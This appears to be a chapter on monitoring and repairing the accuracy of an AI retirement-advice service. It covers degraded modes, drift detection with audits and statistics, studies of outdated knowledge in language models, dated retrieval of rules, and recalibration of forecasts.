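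When the record is missing, the service could ask the client to enter all her facts again. But the service would still lack its previous recommendation and her confirmed wishes about risk, so its new advice might contradict both. For a retirement decision, waiting for the record is better unless she has a deadline.

If two components fail at once, the service should withhold everything listed in either component's row. It should show a notice only when the fault affects the answer to the client's question. For example, a client who asks about the contribution limit doesn't need to know that fund prices are late.

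The plan also needs a rule for returning to normal. If the service switches back at the first successful call, it may alternate between modes for an hour. It could instead wait for ten minutes of normal operation before switching back. It should then recalculate the recommendations it gave in degraded mode and contact clients whose advice changes by more than the tolerance.

### Pausing on purpose

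A provider may also stop a service that works. On 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Betterment suspended trading for about two and a half hours while the American exchanges were open, according to press reports at the time. Clients and outside advisers who used the platform reportedly received no advance notice, and some objected.

Such a pause can help because prices just after the market opens on a turbulent day can be poor. On 24 August 2015, some exchange-traded funds, which robo-advisers typically use, briefly traded far below the value of the shares they held. An automatic program that sold at those prices would have locked in a needless loss. A client who is saving for retirement loses very little by trading at noon instead of half past nine. After the Brexit vote in June 2016, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 3.6% on the first day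 but was back above its pre-vote level within two weeks. The slower re-optimisation that Feng and colleagues suggest for turbulent markets is a milder form of the same idea.

However, the money belongs to the clients. Someone who had decided to sell that morning, perhaps to pay for a house, couldn't, while customers of ordinary brokers could. The later recovery does not justify the decision, because nobody at Betterment could have known that prices would recover. They could have kept falling, and each further 1% drop would have cost a client €100 on a planned sale of €10,000. A pause can also delay the surge in trading instead of preventing it, since all the waiting orders go out when the pause ends.

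The provider can avoid much of this conflict by treating its own decisions differently from its clients' decisions. It can delay automatic rebalancing, which few clients need immediately, but still carry out a sale that a client requests once it has shown her the current price and a warning. It should publish the conditions for a pause beforehand (such as a given gap between buying and selling prices), set a maximum length, and notify clients when the pause starts. Otherwise clients can't tell a deliberate pause from a website crash, and staff can claim that an outage was a deliberate precaution.

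A service that only gives advice has less reason to pause. It can stop issuing new recommendations until it has reliable prices, but still show the client her existing one and answer her questions. If it doesn't respond on such a morning, she may sell everything through another company.

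## Finding out that the advice has become less accurate

The retirement adviser's advice can get worse even when every component works, because tax rules, markets and clients change. To notice the decline, the provider has to keep comparing the advice with some standard of accuracy, and several are possible.

### What accurate advice means

The simplest standard is agreement with current facts and rules. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a legal search system, reports a typical failure. A language model was asked for the 2025 US standard deduction, the amount a single taxpayer under 65 can subtract from her income before it is taxed. It answered $15,350 from memory, but Congress had raised the figure to $15,750. When it reasoned step by step, it got the same wrong number by adding an estimate for inflation to the 2024 figure of $14,600.

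Forecasts need a different standard. If the adviser gives a client an 80% chance of reaching her savings goal and she misses it, the forecast may still have been sound. A set of forecasts is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

How much of a client's money should be in stocks is a matter of judgment, so the requirement sheet uses the range that two qualified advisers accept. Medical testers often use a published guideline instead. *Position* (2026), an essay on the neglect of real treatment outcomes in medical AI, objects that guidelines set generic professional standards and do not describe the best treatment for an individual patient. A system could always follow the guideline and still serve unusual patients badly.

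The client cares most about the outcome, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the advice was. She may lose 15% of her savings in the first year even if the adviser had its facts right, forecast the risk correctly and recommended a suitable portfolio.

### Why outcomes make a poor alarm

A client aged 35 will find out in about thirty years whether she saved enough. Some outcomes can be measured sooner, such as how much she saves in the next three years, but they depend on whether she followed the advice. Suppose the adviser tells 1,000 clients to raise their contributions and half of them do. Three years later, those who followed the advice have saved €9,000 more on average than the others. If the clients who followed it earned more and would have saved €7,000 more anyway, the advice accounts for only €2,000 of the difference.

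Good advice can also remove the evidence that it was needed. If a triage system sends a patient to the emergency department and doctors treat her in time, she may recover so well that the referral looks like a false alarm in her record. A provider that scored the system on such records would mark it down for referrals that prevented harm.

A provider could measure the effect of advice by assigning recommendations at random, but this is acceptable only when all the recommendations being compared suit the client. Day-to-day monitoring therefore has to rely mainly on current rules and expert judgment. Outcomes can be used to check both, but this is slow.

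### What can change

Let x stand for what the system knows about a client and her question, and y for the right advice. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two is

P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x).

P(x) describes who asks and what they ask. P(y|x) describes which advice is right for a client with given facts. Accuracy can fall when either changes.

Suppose the adviser is right for 98% of clients aged 25 to 36, 95% of those aged 37 to 48 and 90% of those aged 49 to 60. If the three groups make up 30%, 40% and 30% of its clients, its overall accuracy is 94.4%. If the mix shifts to 20%, 40% and 40%, accuracy falls to 93.6%, although every client would get the same answer as before. A larger shift can make a system unusable. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a commercial alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because covid had changed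 the hospital's mix of patients and the alarm was going off without good reason. The vendor, Epic, later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A firm that rents a general language model for its adviser usually can't train the model on its own clients' data.

P(y|x) changes when the same facts call for different advice, for example when bonds stop offsetting losses on stocks. Whether an event changes P(y|x) depends on what the provider includes in x. If the interest rate is an input, a rise in rates changes x, and the formula may already handle it, but if the formula has a fixed rate built in, the same rise makes it wrong.

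New rules also change P(y|x), but they usually take effect on a published date, so the provider can prepare. Since 1 January 2025, for example, German tenants have been able to object to a notice of termination on grounds of hardship by email, where previously they had to send a signed letter. Some changes withdraw advice without replacing it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a European urology guideline that dropped its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug's American approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn.

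A language model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, so its advice can become outdated as facts and guidance change. The model may even repeat guidance that was obsolete well before the cutoff, because its training data include old documents. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, a test on neurology questions, one answer relied on a 2010 protocol for determining brain death that no longer matches current guidance.

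### Comparing clients and checking forecasts

The cheapest form of monitoring compares recent clients with earlier ones, which requires no right answers. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each group, the software multiplies the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one, then adds up the results. For the shift in ages above, this gives

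(0.2 − 0.3) × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0 + (0.4 − 0.3) × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.041 + 0 + 0.029 = 0.07.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. The rule ignores the number of clients. With three groups and no real change, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.04 if each period has 100 clients, and about 0.004 if each has 1,000. A PSI of 0.07 is therefore weak evidence of a change with 100 clients per period, but strong evidence with 1,000.

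If the legislature lowers the limit on pension contributions while the clients stay the same, the population stability index (PSI) is 0, but every answer that relies on the old limit is wrong. The comparison also misses changes in combinations of facts if the software checks each fact separately. For example, the share of clients over 48 and the share with mortgages may both stay constant while far more of the older clients have mortgages than before.

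Calibration checks, which compare forecasts with what happened, can reveal errors that other measures miss. Researchers built seven models to predict kidney injury from admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003. Over the following nine years, all seven increasingly overstated the risk but still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

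A large number of clients can make a test of financial forecasts seem more reliable than it is. Suppose the adviser gave 200 clients an 80% chance of reaching a three-year goal and only 140 of them, or 70%, reached it. If the outcomes were independent, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. But all 200 clients lived through the same fall in the stock market, so their outcomes may amount to little more than one observation. Forecasts can also be calibrated without being useful, for example if the adviser gives every client the average chance of success.

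### Dated fact tests

A dated fact test can detect an outdated contribution limit on the day the new one takes effect. Each entry holds a question, the correct value, the period when it applies, the earlier values and the country. The country matters because, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. The provider adds an entry as soon as a new rule is published and tests the whole service every day through the interface that clients use.

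With the earlier values, testers can tell an outdated answer from one that was never right. An outdated value suggests that someone forgot to update a document, while a value that never applied suggests that the service found no document and the model generated a value without a source. Refusals need their own category because saying that the current limit is unknown does less harm than giving an old one.

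The test covers only the rules on the list. A model may also state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), language models did well when asked directly what different versions of a statute contained and when each applied, but they often applied the new version to cases that fell under the old one. Each important rule therefore needs a second question that requires the model to apply the rule. After "What is the contribution limit this year?", the tester can ask "I have already paid in €6,000. How much more can I contribute?"

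### Audit samples

Only an audit checks the advice as a whole. The provider draws a random sample of recent cases, and experts judge whether each recommendation was suitable on the day the client received it. The required number of cases depends on how small a fall the provider wants to detect. Let p₀ be normal accuracy and p₁ the reduced accuracy that should raise an alarm. The usual approximation is

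n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]²/(p₀ − p₁)².

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 90%, this gives

n = (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300)²/0.05² ≈ 150.

Auditing 150 cases takes 50 hours if two advisers spend ten minutes each on every case. The formula slightly overstates the chance of detection because errors come in whole numbers. With 150 cases, the provider has to set the alarm at 13 errors to keep false alarms below 5%, and it then detects the fall in accuracy about 75% of the time. With 180 cases and an alarm at 15 errors, the detection rate reaches 80%.

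Smaller falls take many more cases to detect. The formula gives about 820 for a fall from 95% to 93%. The formula also assumes that the provider knows its normal accuracy. If the provider has to estimate its normal accuracy from an earlier audit of the same size, detecting the fall from 95% to 90% takes about 340 cases in each audit.

Random sampling is poor at detecting errors concentrated in a small group of clients. Suppose 2% of clients ask about the contribution limit and the service gives all of them the old figure. A sample of 150 contains three of these clients on average, and overall accuracy falls by only about two points. If the auditors separately select five questions about the limit, they will find the error at once. The provider should draw such extra cases after every rule change. To avoid distorting the overall accuracy figure, it should leave them out or weight them by how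 common they are.

Experts can be out of date too. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* notes that doctors struggle to keep up with the number of guidelines and revisions. An auditor who remembers last year's limit will approve an answer based on it, so auditors should have the current rules in front of them.

### Quick alarms and false alarms

The number of errors that triggers an alarm determines how quickly the provider notices a fall in accuracy and how often it investigates when accuracy has not fallen. The table assumes an audit of 150 cases a month for a service that answers 100,000 requests a month. The last two columns apply if accuracy falls from 95% to 90% at the start of a month.

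| Alarm at | False alarms while accuracy is 95% | Chance of detection in the first month | Average number of extra unsuitable answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 errors | one every 8 months | 89% | 5,600 |
| 13 errors | one every 26 months | 75% | 6,700 |
| 16 errors | one every 23 years | 43% | 11,600 |

Raising the alarm level from 13 to 16 errors almost eliminates false alarms but exposes clients to nearly 5,000 more unsuitable answers. The right level depends on what happens after an alarm. False alarms are disruptive if they suspend the service, but if an alarm only leads to a second audit of 150 cases, 11 errors is a sensible level. The provider also has to consider how many monitors it runs, because twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per month, will produce at least one false alarm in 64% of months.

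A monthly test starts afresh each time, so it doesn't take account of a run of slightly bad months. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running score instead. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, the provider can add 12 to the score for each unsuitable recommendation and subtract 1 for each suitable one, never letting the score go below zero. The score tends to fall by an average of 0.35 per case at 95% accuracy and rise by an average of 0.3 at 90%. The provider investigates when the score reaches, say, 60, which takes at least five unsuitable recommendations. These weights are less suited to detecting a smaller fall. At 93% accuracy the score still tends to go down, so it could take a very long time to reach 60.

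With an adaptive window, the provider doesn't have to guess the size of the fall in advance. The software keeps a series of recent results, compares the older part with the newer part at every possible split, and discards the older part when the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. At a 5% setting, with a window of 1,000 results split in half, the simplest version detects only differences of at least 15 percentage points, so a slow decline can become large before the software detects it. The method is better suited to signals that software records for every request, such as how often clients reject a recommendation, than to expert audits. However, clients may reject good advice, or accept bad advice because they cannot tell the difference.

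Both methods usually assume that results are independent, but Pan and colleagues point out that streaming data often violate this assumption. On the day of a market fall, hundreds of clients may ask the same question and receive the same wrong answer, which can set off an alarm even without a lasting change.

### How outdated are language models?

An adviser could lose accuracy if its provider relies on a language model's memory, and recent tests indicate how much. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where a medical guideline had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. The researchers suggest this is because newer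 guidance appears less often in the training data. A provider therefore cannot assume that the model is accurate on all guidance from before the cutoff.

Search tools did not always help. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one tool and fell to 76.6% with another. In one case the researchers examined, the model found the right guideline but also found other documents that conflicted with it.

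Law seems to be harder. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 German cases that turned on amendments made after the models' cutoffs, such as the rule on tenants' emails. Without web search or supplied provisions, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored close to 50%. The researchers chose cases in which the old rule gives the wrong result, so a model that confidently applies it does worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Web search raised ChatGPT-5.1's score to 63% and Claude Sonnet 3.7's to 47%. When the software supplied only provisions in force on the date of the case, both models scored between 83% and 87%.

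An adviser also needs old law, for instance when a client asks about last year's tax return. The usual error then is to apply today's rule to the past. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, put 209 questions about French tax law at stated dates to eleven models. Mean accuracy was 3.0% from memory, 2.7% with the current text and 98.3% when the software searched all dated versions of the law. The first two figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and the current text lacked the right answer to 208 of the 209. The third figure shows that the models could answer these questions once they had the right version.

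Outdated knowledge may not be the main reason for wrong figures. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested models on amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law as of given dates. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct value on 46.7% of 880 questions, an outdated value on 6.5% and some other wrong value on 46.4%. Most of these other wrong values appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history.

In a second round of tests, with different models, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for rules that took effect after a model's cutoff. But the newer rules had more superseded values on record, so a random guess was more likely to match one of them. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent superseded value as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7. He does not regard the 17.8-point figure as robust.

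A model given a new rule may not apply all of it. An early test, *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, used five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. GPT-4's agreement with the 2024 guideline rose from 51% to 91% when it had access to the text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter measure to 1,709 guideline revisions. The 14 models tested received both the old recommendation and the new evidence, and another model graded their answers. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%.

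Incomplete answers can still be correct, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision. Of those 144, 61 were clinically incorrect. A typical omission is a condition on who should receive a treatment. An adviser might similarly describe a new tax relief correctly but not mention that it ends above a certain income. This is another reason to test rules through advice as well as direct questions.

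These tests used fixed sets of questions over short periods, and none followed a service in use. They show how out of date a model's knowledge can be, but not how quickly a maintained advisory system becomes less accurate or how soon its provider would notice.

### A triage test at one point in time

A widely reported study of medical triage illustrates the difference between measuring accuracy and measuring drift. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance and suggests how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 responses collected from the service between 9 and 11 January. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They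 tested each version under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks such as a friend's reassurance that the symptoms were nothing serious. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

Where only one level was correct, the service did best with intermediate cases. It was right in 93.0% of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and in 76.9% when she should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35.2% of cases suitable for home care, where it mostly advised an unnecessary appointment. In 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when she should have gone to the emergency department.

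The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. The service underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions lowers the rate of underestimation from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the service fails in real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies its users have. The asthma result is still alarming. The service mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, a sign of failing breathing, but gave reasons to discount it.

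Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a banner offering crisis support appeared unpredictably. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, and in none when the prompt also contained normal laboratory results. A provider that tested only the first version would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

The study measured accuracy over three days, so it contains no evidence of improvement or decline. Later studies don't provide that evidence either, because they used different cases and scales. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 out of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) revealed patients'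 symptoms in stages to 11 models. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Subtracting one study's error rate from another's would mix differences between the models with differences between the tests.

To measure drift, a tester would have to resend the same 960 prompts to the service at regular intervals, repeat each one several times to separate drift from ordinary variation, and correct the reference answers whenever a guideline changes. The tester would also need a second, private set of cases, because Ramaswamy and colleagues have published all their prompts. A later model may have been trained on them and could score higher on them without being any safer for patients.

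## Restoring accuracy without causing new errors

An alarm shows that accuracy has fallen but not why, and the right repair depends on the cause. If the retirement adviser quotes an old contribution limit from an outdated document, retraining the model on recent cases takes weeks and leaves that document in place. If a faulty software update has cut the documents short, adding new ones won't help.

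To narrow down the cause, engineers rerun the failed audit cases, with each client's stored facts, through the version of the service that passed the previous audit. If that version gives suitable advice, a later change to the service probably caused the problem. If it gives the same bad advice, experts ask whether the advice would have been right at the time of that audit. If it would have been, the rules or the world have changed since. If not, the service already had the weakness, and either the previous audit missed it or the service now has more clients of a kind it has always advised badly.

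| Cause | Example | Repair | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule changed | the contribution limit fell | a new dated entry in the documents and the code | the service gives the new limit for this year and the old one for last year |
| Probabilities shifted | clients given an 80% chance succeed 70% of the time | recalibration | forecasts match outcomes in later cases |
| A relation changed | bonds stopped offsetting losses on stocks | retraining | the new model beats the old one on data from after its training period |
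| The pipeline broke | an update truncates documents | a fix, or a return to the earlier version | the failed cases now pass |

Every check should also cover cases that the service handled correctly before, since a repair can break them.

### Giving each rule a start and an end

Suppose a legislature announces in November that it will lower the contribution limit on 1 January. The provider adds an entry with the new limit, the country and the start date, then gives the old entry an end date of 31 December and a link to the new one. When a client asks a question, the service works out which date it concerns, which may be in the past if the question is about last year's tax return. It excludes every entry that was not in force on that date, then ranks the rest by relevance.

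*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store with fields of this kind. The store retires superseded facts instead of deleting them, so they remain available for questions about the past. An earlier version saved space by merging entries that looked nearly identical, which discarded details that later questions needed. That version's score fell to 0.62 on questions about project facts and 0.13 on recalling dialogue.

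The date filter is necessary because ordinary search compares meanings. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well. The same paper cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, which tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

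Two simpler methods are common, and *NuggetIndex* (2026) uses both as baselines. One indexes only the latest version of each document, so the system has no earlier versions to search when a client asks about last year. The model's memory is a poor substitute. In medical tests by Guan and colleagues, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on historical guidelines as on current ones.

The other method lowers a document's relevance score s as it ages, to s × exp(−λ × age). With λ = 0.1 per year, a ten-year-old statute that scores 0.9 for relevance drops to 0.33, while a month-old blog post that scores 0.6 stays at about 0.60. The blog post then ranks higher, even if the statute is still in force. Time-aware ranking can also worsen results for questions about the past. *TimelyRAG* (2026) reports that adding it to a keyword search of company policies slightly improved the ranking for most kinds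 of question, but lowered the quality score for historical ones from 0.186 to 0.157.

Numbers and thresholds belong in ordinary code, in a table with the same dates. A second person checks each new row against the official text. A tester then runs cases dated 31 December and 1 January, with contributions just below and just above the limit. The document store should take its figures from the same table. Otherwise the service may calculate with the new limit and explain the result with the old one.

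Some changes require the service to ask for new information as well as update a value. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* notes that the ninth edition of the lung-cancer staging system, which took effect on 1 January 2025, divides one category in two according to whether the disease has reached one group of lymph nodes or several. A patient's record that contains only the old category does not show which new one applies, so the service has to ask. Similarly, if a tax relief begins to depend on marital status, the adviser has to ask about it as well as consult the new document.

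### When old and new versions arrive together

If the filter fails, the language model receives both the old and the new rule. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the 468 questions. The table shows how often two models then answered correctly, with and without the year on each statement.

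| What the model received | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, with years | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five most similar statements | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| The same, but with the newer of the top two first | 32.9% | 95.7% | 67.7% | 94.4% |
| The best match first, old versions kept below it | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| The best match first, old versions removed | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

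For every question, the last two rows have the same first statement, so the difference must come from the material below it. A provider that checked only whether its search put the current rule first would have rated the two equally.

Moving the newer statement to the top made Qwen2.5-14B worse, but reversing the whole list made it better than with the original search. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar with older models, scored by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of harmful ones. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.9 when the newest came first and 61.0 when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.8 with the newest first and 61.5 with it last. An ordering that suits one model can therefore fail after the provider switches to another.

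Showing dates almost solved the problem in Murshed's test, but not in Ouyang and colleagues' test, which gave each passage's last-modified date and told the models to prefer the latest information. Adding an outdated passage to a current one and two irrelevant ones still raised Llama-3.1-70B's harmful answers from 4.3% to 14.6%. Murshed used single sentences with the year in which each fact held, while Ouyang and colleagues used Wikipedia passages, which are harder to compare. A last-modified date is also less informative, because a page that received a minor edit yesterday may still contain figures that are three years old.

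Removing old versions is therefore safer than relying on the model to choose. In the test by Ouyang and colleagues, merely favouring recent pages in the search reduced the share of searches with an outdated page in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current page from 87% to 70%.

To remove an old version, the software has to recognise that two texts concern the same rule. One method in Murshed's study matched statements by the full name of the person or organisation. It put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later statements shortened the names. A provider can avoid this by giving each rule a permanent identifier, so that "annual allowance" and "contribution limit" lead to the same entry.

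Letting a language model decide what to delete is risky. In one system that Murshed rebuilt, the smaller of two models also deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention. For 13.3% of the facts tested, the search results no longer contained any version of the fact.

Marking an entry as invalid has no effect unless the search checks for the mark. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, correctly marked most superseded facts, but its default search ignored the marks. The search initially ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions, and for 83.3% after Murshed made it use the marks. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) argues that a system should check whether a record is still valid when it reads the record.

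A tester checking a repair should count refusals as well as outdated answers. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) points out that a system can give fewer outdated answers simply by refusing more often.

### When training contradicts the page

Even if the search returns only the current rule, the model may have learned a different one in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and gave them a sentence containing a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first gave their own answer and then saw the sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Facts about popular subjects were harder to displace. In the second condition, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 53.8% of the false answers about popular subjects,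 compared with 84.6% of those about obscure ones.

An adviser should therefore retrieve the rule before the model drafts an answer, and tell the model to answer from the document. When the models in the experiment were told to use their own knowledge instead, they followed the sentence only 6% to 71% of the time.

These results come from facts that rarely change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that the most consistent sign that supplied text would fail to change a model's answer was that the fact changes over time. Tax limits change over time, so an adviser may do worse on them than the 98% or 99% suggests.

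High acceptance rates are also dangerous, because the sentences were false. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) likewise found that a model adopted an update that named the question almost as readily when the update was false as when it was true. Whoever can write to the document store can largely determine the advice, so the provider should restrict that access and record the official source of each entry.

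Telling a model to prefer new evidence does little by itself. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B this instruction in tests of guideline revisions that supplied both the old recommendation and the new evidence. The share of answers that retained outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that fully incorporated the revision rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Revisions that replaced one recommendation with another were especially difficult. The model recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%.

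For a figure such as the contribution limit, the code can insert the value from the dated table, so that the model never has to write it. A tester can check whether the rest of the advice follows the document by putting an invented limit, say €7,350, in a test copy of the store. If the service uses €7,350 in its calculations, it is taking the limit from the document. A test with the real limit would not show this, because the model could have learned that figure in training.

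### Following a guideline step by step

The same approach can cover a whole decision. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone-triage system that uses 314 commercial guidelines written for nurses. A language model reads the nurse's notes, chooses a guideline and answers its yes-or-no questions. Fixed code then goes through the answers from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation.

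The researchers used 566 written cases to compare this system with three other conditions, all using the same model, GPT-5.2. Rounding makes some rows add up to 101%.

| Condition | Correct level of care | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers the questions, code decides | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline and decides | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model searches the web and decides | 50% | 39% | 11% |
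| Model decides from memory | 47% | 44% | 10% |

Most of the improvement came from having the right guideline, which raised accuracy from 47% to 90%. Using code to make the decision added five points and made each recommendation traceable to one question. Searching the web hardly helped, perhaps because the guidelines are commercial products that a search may not find.

The comparison makes the system look better than it is, as its developers concede. The guidelines' publisher wrote each case to test one question in one guideline, and that guideline also defines the correct answer. The 47% is therefore how often an uninformed model chose the same level of care as the publisher, out of 14. When the model had to choose among only five broad levels, it was right 67% of the time.

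The system was right in only 41% and 58% of cases in two external test sets. Clinical experts judged that those case descriptions lacked the detail needed to decide without asking another question, but callers often leave out details too. The system treats any symptom missing from the notes as absent, which is dangerous if nobody asked about it. The developers are working on a version that can ask about missing symptoms.

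An advisory system may make more errors choosing a guideline than following it. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (2025), a model chose the right flowchart out of 100 from a simulated patient's first sentence 84.7% of the time. It then handled 99.1% of the patient's replies acceptably, which includes asking again when a reply was unclear. If errors are independent, a patient whose flowchart has six steps gets the right flowchart and six acceptable steps about 80% of the time (0.847 × 0.991⁶). Showing patients the three closest flowcharts would help, because the right one was among them 95.3% of the time.

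When a guideline changes, a provider using this design replaces the affected questions without changing the model. Neither study tested such a revision, so the provider would still need to run cases on both sides of each change.

### Correcting forecasts that have shifted

If the adviser still ranks clients' chances correctly but states all of them too high, it needs recalibration, which adjusts the forecasting model's output without changing the model. Suppose clients given an 80% chance of reaching their goal succeed 70% of the time. Their odds should have been 7 to 3 instead of 4 to 1, so recalibration multiplies the stated odds by (7/3)/4 = 0.58. If the same correction fits the other forecasts, a stated chance of 90% becomes 84% and one of 50% becomes 37%, and the ranking of clients stays the same.

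The provider estimates a separate correction for each age group from one set of completed cases and checks it on a later set. If forecasts were too high for young clients and too low for older ones, a single correction would make one group's forecasts worse. The provider should also include clients who started in different years, or the correction may mostly reflect one market fall and make later forecasts too pessimistic.

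### Intervals that adjust themselves

Some forecasts take the form of a range, such as "your savings will be worth between €96,000 and €104,000 next month". In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès give a way to keep such ranges honest while conditions change. The service stores the sizes of its recent forecast errors. If it wants to miss 10% of the time, it makes the range wide enough to have contained 90% of those errors. After each outcome, it updates the working error rate α(t):

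α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and error(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss moves the working rate from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. The next range must contain 94.5% of recent errors, so it is wider. A hit moves the rate from 0.1 to 0.105 and narrows the range slightly. Nine hits offset one miss, so the method holds the long-run miss rate at 10%.

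The guarantee requires no assumptions about how markets behave. With these settings, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 19/T. After 1,000 forecasts it must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, but after 100 it could still be as high as 29%.

None of this guarantees any one client a 90% chance that the range will contain their outcome. If half the clients are cautious and half hold mostly stocks, the ranges could contain the outcome for every cautious client and only 80% of the others, and the average would still be 90%. The ranges could also succeed in every calm month and fail in a crash, when clients most need them. They may even be useless, because three misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.1 to −0.035, and at or below zero the method returns a range that includes every possible value. It then takes eight hits to bring the rate back above zero.

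The method also needs prompt outcomes, so it suits monthly forecasts but not forecasts of savings at retirement.

### Retraining, and learning from one's own advice

If bonds no longer offset losses on stocks, a portfolio model trained when they did needs retraining. For a portfolio with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, typical yearly movements of 16% for stocks and 6% for bonds give an overall movement of 9.2% if their correlation is −0.3, and 11.0% if it is +0.5. A client who chose the portfolio for its stability is then taking about a fifth more risk than the model calculates.

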